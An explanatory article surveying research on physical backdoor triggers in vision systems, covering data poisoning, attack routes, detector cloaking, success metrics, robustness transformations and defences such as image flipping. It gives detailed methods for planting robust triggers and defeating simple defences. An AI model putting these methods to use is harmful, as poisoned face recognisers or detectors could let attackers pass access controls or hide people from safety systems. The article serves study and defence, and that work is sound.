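# Physical-World Backdoor Triggers in Vision Systems

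## What a physical backdoor trigger is and how attacks are measured

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule, learned during training, that changes the model's output only when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. On all other inputs the model behaves normally. In vision systems, which recognise faces, read traffic signs or find pedestrians in video, the trigger can be physical, meaning that it exists in the scene and reaches the model through a camera or other sensor. Examples include a sticker, a hat or a pair of glasses.

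Suppose a face classifier controls an office door by labeling each camera photograph with one of ten employees' names. Someone has tampered with its training so that it outputs person A's name whenever a certain pair of sunglasses is in the picture. Anyone wearing the glasses can therefore get in as person A. The classifier still identifies all ten employees correctly when the glasses are absent, so nobody has a reason to suspect anything. The glasses are an ordinary pair from a shop and would have no special effect on a classifier trained without tampering.

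### How training plants the rule

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the method that later attacks reuse. The attacker picks some training images at random, makes a copy of each with the trigger in it, gives the copies whatever label suits the attack, and adds them to the training set as "poisoned images". Training then runs as usual. In the office door example, the poisoned images are photographs of all ten employees wearing the sunglasses, each labeled "person A".

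Gu and colleagues explain a backdoor by imagining two networks side by side. One names faces, the other checks only for sunglasses, and a small final step overrides the name when the second network detects them. An attacker usually cannot add a network, because the customer has fixed the architecture, so training has to build the sunglasses check into the weights of the existing network. This proved easy in a test on handwritten digits, where Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to assign the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of the marked digits. They also found first-layer filters that appeared to detect only the trigger.

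Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, who photographed volunteers wearing everyday objects as triggers, write the training problem as one minimisation:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i) \; + \; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta, x'_j, y_t)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the label. Each $x_i$ is one of n clean photographs, and $y_i$ is its correct name. Each $x'_j$ is one of m photographs with the trigger, and $y_t$ is person A, the name the attacker wants the model to give. The left-hand sum is the clean loss, and the right-hand sum is the attack loss.

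A classifier that ignored the sunglasses would have a high attack loss, and one that labeled everybody "person A" would have a high clean loss. Both sums come close to zero only when the classifier identifies each face correctly unless the person is wearing the sunglasses, in which case it outputs "person A". Nobody has to program that rule or change the training software, because the two sums together are the ordinary training loss on a data set with some bad entries.

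Suppose the office's training set holds 400 photographs, 300 clean and 100 poisoned. The poisoning rate, m/(n+m), is then 100/400, or 25%. The rate roughly indicates how hard an attack is to carry out, since somebody has to take or edit each poisoned picture and get it past whoever checks the data.

Papers define the poisoning rate differently. The formula in *BadNets* divides by the clean images alone, which would give the same attack a rate of 33%. Definitions vary even more for object detectors, models that find and label many objects in one image. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, re-ran several published attacks and found that some papers count poisoned images and others count poisoned objects. In another attack, the rate was the probability of pasting a triggered object into an empty patch of the scene. A rate of 5% can therefore mean quite different amounts of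 tampering in different papers.

The sunglasses pictures are an example of dirty-label poisoning, because a photograph of person B is labeled as person A, an error that a careful human checker would catch. In clean-label poisoning, the labels look correct to such a checker. Attackers who use patches, stickers and printed objects typically relabel the poisoned images, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025). *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) also distinguishes dirty-label from clean-label poisoning, and it separates targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong answer, from untargeted ones, which succeed with any wrong answer.

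### Physical triggers, digital triggers and adversarial patches

A digital trigger is one that somebody adds by editing the image file. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, who worked mostly with a small chessboard pattern, give the formula:

$$x_{\text{poisoned}} = \alpha \otimes x_{\text{trigger}} + (1-\alpha) \otimes x$$

The symbol ⊗ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, x is the original image, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows. Chan and colleagues mostly used 0.5. For three of their four attacks, they found that α made little difference and that 0.1, which leaves the chessboard almost invisible, was enough. A 10% chessboard is easy to add in an image editor, but it can't be stuck on a wall as a physical trigger.

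The bigger difference comes once the model is in service, when an attacker using a digital trigger needs access to each image file between the camera and the model. Someone with that much access to the office door's computer may have simpler ways to open the door. Wenger and colleagues call such access a strong assumption, which is why they studied objects that people can wear. An attacker using a physical trigger only has to walk up to the camera, but gives up control over the trigger's size, angle, lighting and sharpness in the image, which now depend on the scene.

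An attack can use a digital trigger in training and a physical one at test time. In digital insertion, the attacker pastes a picture of a physical trigger into the training images instead of photographing the object in the scene, then uses the real object when the model runs. Gu and colleagues trained a detector this way, and it labelled a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign had a real yellow sticky note on it. Results from experiments that use digital triggers in both training and testing give little idea of how a real object would perform.

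An adversarial patch can look much like a physical backdoor trigger in a photograph, but an attacker optimises it to fool a model whose training nobody tampered with. Earlier researchers, for instance, made eyeglasses with printed frames that mislead normally trained face recognisers. Those frames exploit a weakness that was already in the model (Gu and colleagues liken such weaknesses to bugs), whereas the office sunglasses work only because somebody trained the classifier to respond to them. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) distinguishes the two by timing: an adversarial attack alters the input at test time, while a backdoor comes from deliberate mistraining.

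An attacker can use a patch without access to training, but optimisation, usually for a specific model, determines what the patch looks like. With a backdoor, the attacker needs that access but can then use almost any object as the trigger. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* that backdoors also hold up better than patches in real scenes, where movement, distance and creased fabric quickly weaken a printed pattern. They may well be right, but they base this on earlier papers that used different models and scenes, which is weaker evidence than a side-by-side test.

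### Three ways in

How does an attacker get at the training? Ma and colleagues list three routes, and they differ in how much the attacker controls.

One way to plant a backdoor is to supply training data. Collecting and labelling images is tedious, so companies pay others to do it or download a public data set. The attacker controls only some of the images and their labels. The victim picks the architecture and runs the training, and the attacker may never see the finished model. In the office door example, the attacker could be a contractor who takes the staff photographs. Ma and colleagues point out that training data for object detectors are especially hard to audit, because each image contains many objects and one missing or wrong bounding box looks like an ordinary mistake.

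An attacker can also train the model for someone else. In the arrangement that Gu and colleagues describe, the customer sends the trainer a description of the network and a training set, and gets back a set of weights. The customer then measures accuracy on validation images that the trainer has never seen, and accepts the model if the accuracy reaches an agreed level. The trainer must keep the architecture but can otherwise do anything during training, including adding poisoned images, changing the learning rate, rewriting the loss, or even setting weights by hand. The validation images almost certainly contain no sunglasses of the kind used as the trigger, so the customer's only check cannot reveal the backdoor.

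The remaining route is to publish a pretrained model. Many developers download a general model and fine-tune it, training it a little further on their own images. The attacker fully controls the original training but not the fine-tuning, and usually does not know what the new task will be. The backdoor therefore has to survive further training on clean data chosen by the developer.

Results for one attack route do not carry over to another without further testing. For example, an attack that needs a special loss function may work well for a dishonest trainer, but a contractor who only takes the photographs cannot use it.

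### How an object detector works

A face classifier assigns one label to each image, while an object detector must identify and locate an unknown number of objects, so an attacker has more outputs to target.

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "person" and a confidence between 0 and 1. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies each one and adjusts its edges. A one-stage detector such as YOLO predicts classes and positions in a single pass. With both types, the user sets a confidence threshold, often 0.5, and ignores every box below it.

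Researchers check the position of a detector's box by comparing it with one that a human drew. They use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes, and a detector's box usually counts as correct if it scores at least 0.5. If two 100-by-100-pixel boxes are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. At an offset of 50 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.33, although half of each box still overlaps the other.

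Many detectors produce several overlapping boxes for the same object and use non-maximum suppression to remove the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Detectors commonly do this separately for each class, so a "stop sign" box and a "speed limit" box on the same sign can both stay in the output.

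A backdoor can corrupt an object detector's output in three ways. In cloaking, the detector draws no box around an object that is there. In misclassification, it draws the box in the right place but assigns the wrong class. With a phantom object, it draws a box where there is no object. *ODPure* (2026) calls cloaking "disappearance" and phantom objects "generation". *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) cites an attack, Detector Collapse, in which one backdoor causes all three effects across a whole scene.

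Chan and colleagues showed that each effect requires only a small change to the poisoning method. To create a phantom object, the attacker puts the trigger somewhere in a training image and adds a false box around it, with a label such as "person". To cause misclassification, the attacker puts the trigger on a real object and changes its class but leaves its box unchanged. To cloak a real object, the attacker puts the trigger on it and deletes its box.

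The effects were not equally easy to produce. Chan and colleagues tried them on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 with digital triggers:

| Effect | Poisoning rate | Trigger size in pixels | Attack success | Success after fine-tuning on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom object | 10% | 9 × 9 | 95–98% | 92–94% |
| Misclassification of the object with the trigger | 30% | 29 × 29 | 59–88% | about 18% |
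| Cloaking | 20% | 29 × 29 | 55–80% | 51–63% |

Their explanation is that a phantom only requires the model to memorise the trigger, while cloaking requires the trigger to cancel out the features of a visible person. The last column, which is relevant to the pretrained route, shows that phantoms survived fine-tuning almost unchanged and misclassification mostly did not. Chan and colleagues attribute this to classes that differed between the two data sets ("tv" covered computers and laptops in one and only televisions in the other). All of these results are for patterns in image files rather than physical triggers, so the order of difficulty may be more reliable than the percentages.

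Cloaking usually lowers the detector's confidence in an object to below the detection threshold, not to zero. In the same experiments, the average confidence for a person fell from above 0.75 without the trigger to below 0.22 with it.

Ma and colleagues could not reliably hide people from Faster R-CNN just by leaving their boxes out of the training labels. They think this is because the region-proposal stage trains on a random sample of the background, which often excludes the person without a box. They got around this by altering the training process itself, as a dishonest trainer could.

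Dunnett and colleagues did the same in a more general way. For every predicted box that overlaps an object with the trigger, they add a penalty to the loss:

$$-\log\left[1 - \sigma(z - \tau)\right]$$

Here z is the model's raw score for the object's true class, τ is a cut-off, and σ maps the difference between them to the range from 0 to 1. The penalty is close to zero while z is well below the cut-off, and it grows without limit as z rises above it. Training therefore suppresses the true class, and the poisoned labels replace it with either another class (misclassification) or nothing (cloaking). On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, this method hid 97 to 98% of objects carrying a digital trigger from three different detectors. The result applies to dishonest trainers, so it is of little help to a company worried about bought-in data.

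### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images, or video frames, on which the model does what the attacker wants. If the door camera takes 60 test photographs of people in the sunglasses and the classifier labels 57 of them as person A, the rate is 95%. Clean accuracy is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger.

Attack success rate and clean accuracy mean little on their own. A classifier that labeled everyone "person A" would have a perfect attack success rate if person A were the target, but it would be useless for recognizing anyone else. A classifier with no backdoor can have excellent clean accuracy. An attacker needs both because, as in *BadNets*, the customer tests the model's clean accuracy before accepting it, and the backdoor is useful only if the trigger then works. In one of the face models that Wenger and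 colleagues trained with clip-on earrings as the trigger, attack success was 85%, but clean accuracy had fallen from 100% to 63%, so few customers would accept the model.

An attack success rate should also be compared with a baseline. The models that Wenger and colleagues trained without a backdoor still had an attack success rate of 10%, presumably because about one in ten test photographs showed the target person, whom the model correctly named. A detector might also miss an object just because the trigger covers part of it. Chan and colleagues checked for this by showing their cloaking triggers to clean detectors, which missed fewer than 5% of the objects.

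For detectors, clean accuracy usually means mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold tends to raise recall and reduce precision. The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. Chan and colleagues count a box as right at an IoU of 0.5, whereas Dunnett and colleagues average over stricter thresholds up to 0.95, which gives lower figures for the same detector. It therefore makes sense to compare a backdoored model with its clean counterpart under the same rule. By that measure, the penalty in *BadDet+* lowered mAP in the cloaking test by about one point for two of the detectors and by six points for the third, DINO (from 50.4 to 44.4).

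Attack success is harder to measure for a detector than for a classifier, and some published figures are misleading. Under the usual definition, a misclassification attack succeeds if the detector reports the attacker's class on the object, even if it also reports the true class. Dunnett and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the share of triggered objects whose true class the detector still reports. They trained Faster R-CNN with the *BadDet* method and tested it on photographs of real traffic signs with a blue square on them. Attack success was 94%, but the detector still reported the true class on 99% of the signs. A car using that detector would have received two contradictory labels for nearly every sign, and its response would have depended on the software that handles the detector's output. With YOLOv5, the same method had an attack success of 82%, and the detector reported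 the true class on only 22% of the signs.

Measurements of cloaking have a similar problem. Some papers measure it by the drop in mAP on images full of triggers, but mAP also falls when a detector draws duplicate or badly placed boxes. Dunnett and colleagues re-tested one such attack, by Luo and colleagues, by counting individual objects, and found that it hid 29% of them from one detector, 44% from another and 98% from a third.

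In video, Ma and colleagues count the frames in which no box matches the person wearing the trigger with an IoU of at least 0.5. Taken literally, this counts a frame as a successful attack even if the detector finds the person but draws the box too small. Frames are also very short, so at 60 frames a second, a cloaking attack with a 90% success rate still leaves the person visible in six frames every second on average. That may be enough for a system that tracks people from frame to frame. It also matters whether the failures are scattered or come in one long run, which an average doesn't show.

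Both metrics can also miss a backdoor that responds to objects other than its intended trigger. If the door classifier reported person A for anyone in any dark glasses, attack success would be perfect, and clean accuracy would look fine as long as nobody in the clean test photographs wore sunglasses. To catch this, a tester needs to include lookalikes of the trigger, as Ma and colleagues did when they dressed people in shirts of the same style in other colours.

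## Computer tests of what distance, angle and lighting do to a trigger

An attacker who edits image files can put the same pixels in every training and test image, but a camera almost never records an object the same way twice. If someone wearing the office sunglasses stands further back, the glasses cover fewer pixels. If she turns her head, they look narrower and one lens may go out of view. Lighting changes their colour, and movement or poor focus blurs their edges.

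Printing and compression also change a trigger. When an attacker trains on a digital picture and then prints it, the printer can't reproduce every colour on the screen, and glossy paper reflects nearby lamps. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards fine detail in each.

Researchers can simulate most of these changes on a computer, which lets them test thousands of images with little effort and vary one factor at a time.

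### How many pixels a sticker covers

Distance is the easiest change to calculate. For an object that faces the camera near the middle of the picture:

$$\text{width in pixels} = \frac{W}{2\tan(\varphi/2)} \times \frac{s}{d}$$

Here W is the width of the image in pixels, φ is the camera's horizontal field of view, s is the width of the object, and d is its distance from the camera.

A camera that records images 3,840 pixels wide with a 70° horizontal field of view has a focal length of about 2,742 pixels, so a 10 cm sticker spans about 27 pixels at 10 m and 5 at 60 m. Turning the sticker 60° away from the camera halves its apparent width, to about 14 pixels at 10 m. If the wearer walks across the picture at 1.5 m a second and the exposure lasts a fiftieth of a second, the sticker moves 3 cm, which blurs it by about 8 pixels at 10 m.

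Many detectors shrink the image before processing it. At a width of 640 pixels, a sixth of the original, the sticker spans about 5 pixels at 10 m and under 1 at 60 m. At 60 m it fills little more than half of one pixel, so its colour mixes with the background and any pattern on it is lost. Training can't recover detail lost in resizing, although software that processes the full image in pieces would keep more of it.

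Triggers in digital experiments are often much larger than this. For example, Chan and colleagues used a 29-pixel chessboard for cloaking. A real object would have to be about 63 cm wide at 10 m, or 3.8 m wide at 60 m, to span 29 pixels in the resized image.

### Moving, resizing and recolouring a trigger

In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) measured how well a digital trigger works when it is moved from its training position. They used the *BadNets* method on two image classifiers and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel black and grey square in the bottom right corner. It worked on 100% of test images in its original position, but on fewer than half after a shift of 2 to 3 pixels.

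A 3-pixel shift moves a square of that size entirely off its old position, but the shift is less than a tenth of the picture's width. Someone standing in front of a door camera could easily move a trigger that far by leaning to one side.

When Li and colleagues darkened the trigger's grey pixels, the attack's success rate fell sharply, but lightening them made little difference. A longer version of the study, *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020), also altered the colours of whole images that carried a black and white square. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time after changes in hue, contrast, brightness and saturation, and after random noise strong enough to cut the classifier's accuracy on images without the trigger from 94% to 36%. Black next to white probably remains distinctive under changes that would hide a grey mark, so results about lighting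 may depend heavily on which trigger researchers choose.

Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, found more tolerance in a face recogniser that can identify 2,622 people. Other researchers had given the model a backdoor triggered by a square with a pattern optimised for it. Pasquini and Böhme altered only the square before pasting it into each photograph. The unaltered square succeeded on 89% of the photographs. Shrinking the square reduced success far more than enlarging it, and covering its inner or upper left part reduced success more than removing the same number of pixels at random. Sharpening had almost no effect, and an extra round of JPEG compression changed success by about one percentage point. Success never fell below half when the alteration was too slight for a person to notice.

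They then repeated the tests on a model that estimates age, and attack success never fell below 40%, even with the trigger completely covered. The model was already inaccurate, and nearly all its mistakes were now predictions of the attacker's class. Without the covered-trigger test, those mistakes would have looked like evidence of a very robust trigger.

Object detectors can be just as sensitive to position. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested DETR, a transformer-based detector that relates every part of an image to every other part. They put a patch in the top left corner of training images 640 pixels wide and relabelled every object in those images "person". They tried the patch at 144 positions across the test images. On average, patches 10 to 40 pixels wide succeeded only about 4% of the time. Within an 80-by-80-pixel area around the training position, the average was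 13% for a 10-pixel patch and 51% for a 50-pixel one. A 50-pixel patch in its trained position succeeded 87% of the time, but less often when they resized it.

Earlier detector studies mostly missed this problem because, as Dunnett and colleagues point out, each tested only one trigger position, such as the top left or the centre of the object.

### Flipping and shrinking the image as a defence

Someone who runs a model can exploit this sensitivity without knowing what the trigger looks like. Li and colleagues tested two ways of altering every image before the classifier processes it. Flip mirrors the image left to right. ShrinkPad shrinks the image by a few pixels, then adds a black border of random width on each side to restore its original size. ShrinkPad therefore leaves the trigger slightly smaller and in a new place.

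Flip cut the success of the *BadNets* attack from 100% to about 1%, and ShrinkPad with a 4-pixel reduction cut it to under 2%. Both also worked on a fainter version of the trigger. Flip lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, and ShrinkPad lowered it by about three to four. Neither needs retraining, so an operator who has bought a finished model can use either.

Flip had no effect on a clean-label attack with a symmetrical trigger, because the mirrored trigger looked the same as the original. ShrinkPad still reduced that attack's success rate to below 5%.

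To see why moving the trigger worked, Li and colleagues mapped the pixels that most affected the classifier's output. When the trigger was in the same place as in training, those pixels were mainly in the trigger. After ShrinkPad, they were mainly in the pictured object, and the classifier gave the correct label again.

### Training on transformed triggers

The attacker can respond by varying the trigger during training. In the notation of the earlier training formula, the new objective is:

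$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i) \; + \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta, T(x'_j), y_t)\right]$$

T is a random transformation, such as a flip or a change of size, from a set $\mathcal{T}$ that the attacker chooses, and 𝔼 means an average over that set. The clean loss is the same as before. The attack loss is now low only if the trigger works across the whole set, including when the trigger is smaller, shifted or mirrored. An exact average would require every version of every poisoned image, so in practice training applies one random transformation each time a poisoned image comes up.

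Li and colleagues used a random flip followed by a random shrink of up to 4 pixels. The table shows attack success for the two classifiers they tested:

| Attack | Training | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | Standard | 100% | 1% | 2% |
| *BadNets* | With transformations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean-label | Standard | 96–99% | 96–99% | 4–5% |
| Clean-label | With transformations | 86–96% | 86–97% | 91–99% |

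The classifier might have learned to connect the black border itself with the attacker's label, which would have made the border a trigger. Li and colleagues ruled this out by giving clean training images the same flips and borders.

When the defender shrank images by more than the 4 pixels used in training, the attack succeeded far less often. The clean-label attack had fewer poisoned images to learn from, and the wider the range of shrinking in training, the less often its trigger worked on ordinary test images.

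A victim might do some of this training by accident. Developers commonly crop and flip training images at random so that a model copes better with new pictures. Li and colleagues added the trigger after cropping, which kept it in a fixed position. If a company cropped images that already contained the trigger, its position would vary, and the resulting backdoor would probably be less fragile than the one in their experiment.

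In a small physical test, they printed some CIFAR-10 pictures that already contained the trigger and photographed them from near and far. The classifier with standard backdoor training gave the correct labels, but the one trained on transformed triggers labelled every picture "deer", as the attacker wanted. They showed only a few photographs and gave no success rate. The trigger was part of a flat print, so it couldn't bend, cast a shadow or move relative to the rest of the picture.

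### Five transformations for a face recogniser

Xue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, tried the same idea on triggers that people wore. Their method, PTB (physical transformations for backdoors), starts with photographs of people wearing the trigger. In each round of training, a poisoned photograph has a 50% chance of staying unchanged, so that the trigger also works under easy conditions. Otherwise it goes through five transformations:

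- scaling to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its size, for distance
- turning by 0 to 90° horizontally and vertically, for the camera's viewing angle
- rotation within the picture, for a tilted head
- a change in brightness
- random noise, for imperfections in the camera and the software

The scaling range is narrow, equivalent to moving a face normally 2 m from the camera to distances between about 1.7 and 2.5 m. Face recognisers usually crop and resize the face first, which removes much of the difference in size, but resizing can't restore detail lost at long range. Rotating a flat photograph is also a crude substitute for turning a head, since it can't reveal the far cheek or an ear, and a photograph rotated 90° has no visible width.

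Xue and colleagues used VGGFace, a standard face-recognition model, to identify 100 people from 10,000 training images. They taped a black square, 6 cm wide, to the attacker's forehead and photographed it under "simple" conditions, facing the camera, and under "complex" ones, with various physical disturbances at once. They repeated the attack with five different target people, using 20 photographs for each setting. They also tried a black triangle and a pair of black-framed glasses, and moved the square to the chin. The average success rates were:

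| Trigger | Simple, without PTB | Simple, with PTB | Complex, without PTB | Complex, with PTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Square on chin | 87% | 97% | 10% | 75% |
| Triangle | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |

These differences are large, and PTB helped every trigger under complex conditions. But each run used only 20 photographs, so a single photograph changes the result by five percentage points. For the square on the forehead, the five runs with PTB ranged from 65% to 90%.

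In a separate test on one target, with 50 poisoned images (a poisoning rate of 0.5%), the attack's success rate under complex conditions was 90% with PTB and 15% without it. Adding more images without transformations didn't help much, apparently because the attack needed more varied images of the trigger.

The experiment doesn't show which of the five transformations mattered, because training applied them together and the test photographs mixed the disturbances. One or two transformations might have been enough.

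Xue and colleagues describe PTB as data poisoning, but a contractor who only supplies photographs can't transform them afresh in every training round, as a dishonest trainer could. He could hand over transformed copies instead, but that would raise the poisoning rate and add some odd-looking faces that a checker might notice.

### A trigger that scales with the person

In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023) wanted to hide people from the detector YOLOv5. Their trigger was a digital picture of a human face, which they scaled to the box around each person in the training images. They did this because a picture printed on a real T-shirt looks smaller when its wearer is farther away, while a trigger pasted at a constant size would look huge on distant people and tiny on close ones.

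At a poisoning rate of 10%, the variable-size trigger hid 86% of the people in test images, while triggers with a fixed size between 20 and 120 pixels hid 31 to 50%. The backdoored detector's average precision for people without the trigger was 74.1, against 75.0 for a clean detector. The test triggers probably also scaled with each person, which would favour the variable-size trigger, but the size of a real T-shirt in an image also varies with the size of its wearer.

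Qian and colleagues also trained detectors with transformations similar to those in PTB (distance, rotation, brightness or noise), one at a time. None of the transformations hid more than 24% of the people. They conclude that physical backdoor attacks designed for image classifiers don't work on object detectors, but their test is too narrow to show this because PTB combines its transformations.

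Qian and colleagues next used "malicious adversarial training". The attacker takes a partly trained backdoored detector and searches for the change to the trigger's pixels that most disrupts the features the detector extracts from the trigger. Training then continues with the altered trigger and the attacker's label. This method trains on the hardest disturbances the search can find, whereas the earlier formula averages over a list of typical ones. The attacker must control the training process, which Qian and colleagues assume is the case.

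To test this, they added simulated weather and other disturbances to images with the trigger. The table compares the variable-size trigger alone with the version that had the extra training:

| Simulated disturbance | Variable size only | With extra training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 81% |
| Random noise, variance 0.3 | 59% | 82% |
| Motion blur, level 20 | 76% | 81% |
| Motion blur, level 50 | 21% | 34% |
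| Rain, 250 drops | 69% | 76% |
| Colour saturation × 0.8 | 55% | 68% |
| Colour saturation × 1.2 | 16% | 38% |

The extra training helped most against random noise, perhaps because the noise closely resembles the pixel changes used in that training. It helped little against heavy blur, which erases the trigger's features. The last two rows are meant to represent lighting, but changing the saturation only makes colours duller or more vivid, and can't produce a shadow across half a shirt or glare from a lamp.

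A person in a flat image also cannot be turned around, so Qian and colleagues used 3D graphics software to put the trigger on the T-shirts of virtual people, with exact control over each condition. The fully trained attack hid these people in 100% of images at 2 m and 79% at 12 m. With a baseline backdoored detector, the rate fell from 92% to 13% over the same distances. Turning the person reduced the full method's success more than distance did, from 100% when they faced the camera to 75% at 30° and 29% at 60°. All the published rates in this test are multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests only 24 images per condition.

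### Checking the simulations against real objects

Virtual people are useful because the experimenter can turn one by 30° without changing anything else. When a trigger fails in an ordinary photograph, the cause could be its size, its angle, the light or some combination. The simulated results can therefore show weak points, such as the steep loss at 60°, more clearly than the PTB study's mixed photographs.

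A simulation contains only the changes its designers thought of. Training has the same limitation, as the 4-pixel cut-off in the ShrinkPad experiment showed. Varying one factor at a time also misses their combined effects. A distant trigger that loses a fifth of its success to size and another fifth to blur might lose far more when both apply, because a few blurred pixels may contain no recognisable pattern.

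Pasquini and Böhme made the most direct comparison between simulated and real triggers. They printed their square trigger on rigid boards and asked eight volunteers to hold it beside their faces in front of a webcam. A frame on the screen showed them where to place it, so that each real photograph had a matching digital image with the same shift, rotation or size. Attack success was similar for the two, although the recogniser's confidence was generally lower with the printed trigger. This supports using simulation for simple changes of position and size. It is weaker evidence for creased fabric or a trigger that someone carries past a camera without an on-screen guide.

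Filmed tests show the same general trend as computer tests. In *Detector Collapse* (2024), for instance, fixed-pattern triggers became much less reliable as distance and angle changed. The percentages from computer tests carry over less well to filmed ones. Qian and colleagues printed their trigger on a real T-shirt and recorded nine phone videos. The full method hid the wearer in 36 to 78% of cases, compared with 3 to 22% for the baseline.

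Rain lowered the attack's success rate in both the digital and virtual tests, but the three rainy videos had rates of 61 to 78%, generally higher than the 36 to 63% in the sunny outdoor videos. Rain is unlikely to have helped the attack. The videos also differed in distance and angle, which may have affected the rates more than the weather did.

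## Photographs of people and objects carrying a trigger

Photographs of real triggers include details that the computer tests left out, such as glasses slipping down a nose, creases in fabric, and lighting that a brightness setting can't imitate. But researchers have to buy the objects, recruit people and take every picture, so these studies use only a few dozen to a few thousand photographs.

### Glasses on five friends

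Chen, Liu and colleagues used glasses as triggers in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), which appeared the same year as *BadNets*. Their attacker is an insider who can secretly add a few images to a company's training set but knows nothing about the model or the other images. Most of their tests used DeepID, a face classifier they trained from scratch to identify 1,283 people in about 600,000 video frames.

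Chen and colleagues started with digital triggers. When they pasted a picture of purple sunglasses onto 57 training faces, the attack succeeded around 90% of the time. To get poisoned images past a human checker, they then pasted the glasses at 20% opacity in training and at full opacity in testing. With 57 poisoned images, the purple sunglasses still worked more than 90% of the time, but a large pair of black-framed glasses worked only 7% of the time. They suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they covered more of the area around the eyes. With 577 poisoned images, every pair worked more than 90% of the time.

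For the physical test, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, first in red-framed reading glasses and then in black sunglasses, for a total of 50 photographs. For each pair of glasses, they kept one friend's five photographs for testing and used the other four friends' 20 as poisoned images. They also added up to 180 images with faint pasted glasses, because they found that the attack needed both the photographs and the pasted images.

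With the sunglasses and 40 poisoned images, the attack worked on every photograph of two friends. For the other three, it never worked on every photograph, even with 200 poisoned images. The reading glasses were less effective, but after 80 poisoned images they worked on at least one photograph in five for each friend. The attack worked on some photographs that showed little more than the side of the glasses.

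Chen and colleagues consider a trigger a severe threat even if it works in only one photograph in five, since an attacker needs only one angle that works. That is reasonable for a door that allows unlimited attempts, but less so for one that blocks further attempts after three failures.

The choice of model mattered too. When they repeated the test on VGG-Face, retraining only its last layer, one friend's reading glasses worked in all five photographs after 20 poisoned images, whereas 200 had not been enough on DeepID. With so few photographs, some of this variation is probably due to chance. A trigger that works 70% of the time would succeed on all five about one time in six.

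The 40 poisoned images are better compared with the target's own images than with the full set of 600,000, because DeepID received the same number of images of each person in each round of training. The average person had fewer than 500 images, so 40 more would make up about 8% of that person's total. The poisoning rate across the full set was less than 0.01%, which makes the attack look easier than it was.

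### Seven objects and ten volunteers

Wenger and colleagues ran a much larger test. They used a phone to take 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, against various backgrounds. In 535 photographs the volunteers had no trigger, and in the other 2,670 they wore one of seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The attacker they assume resembles the contractor in the office example.

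The researchers started with three networks that already recognised faces, replaced each network's last layer with one that identified the ten volunteers, and retrained the last two layers. Because they had few photographs, they flipped the training images, rotated them by up to 30° and shifted them by up to 10% of their width or height. This also varied the trigger's position, like the deliberate transformations in the previous section.

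A poisoning rate of 25% meant about 143 poisoned photographs alongside 428 clean ones. The table shows attack success at that rate, averaged over runs with each volunteer as the target, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
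| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

On VGG16, every trigger except the earrings worked almost perfectly and lowered clean accuracy by at most two points. Results were worse on the other two networks, where dot stickers lowered clean accuracy by nine or ten points. The classifier then misidentified about one ordinary photograph in ten, which a customer checking the model might well notice. Only the sunglasses had an attack success rate above 90% and a clean accuracy of at least 99% on all three networks. Most of the six effective triggers also evaded four existing backdoor defences.

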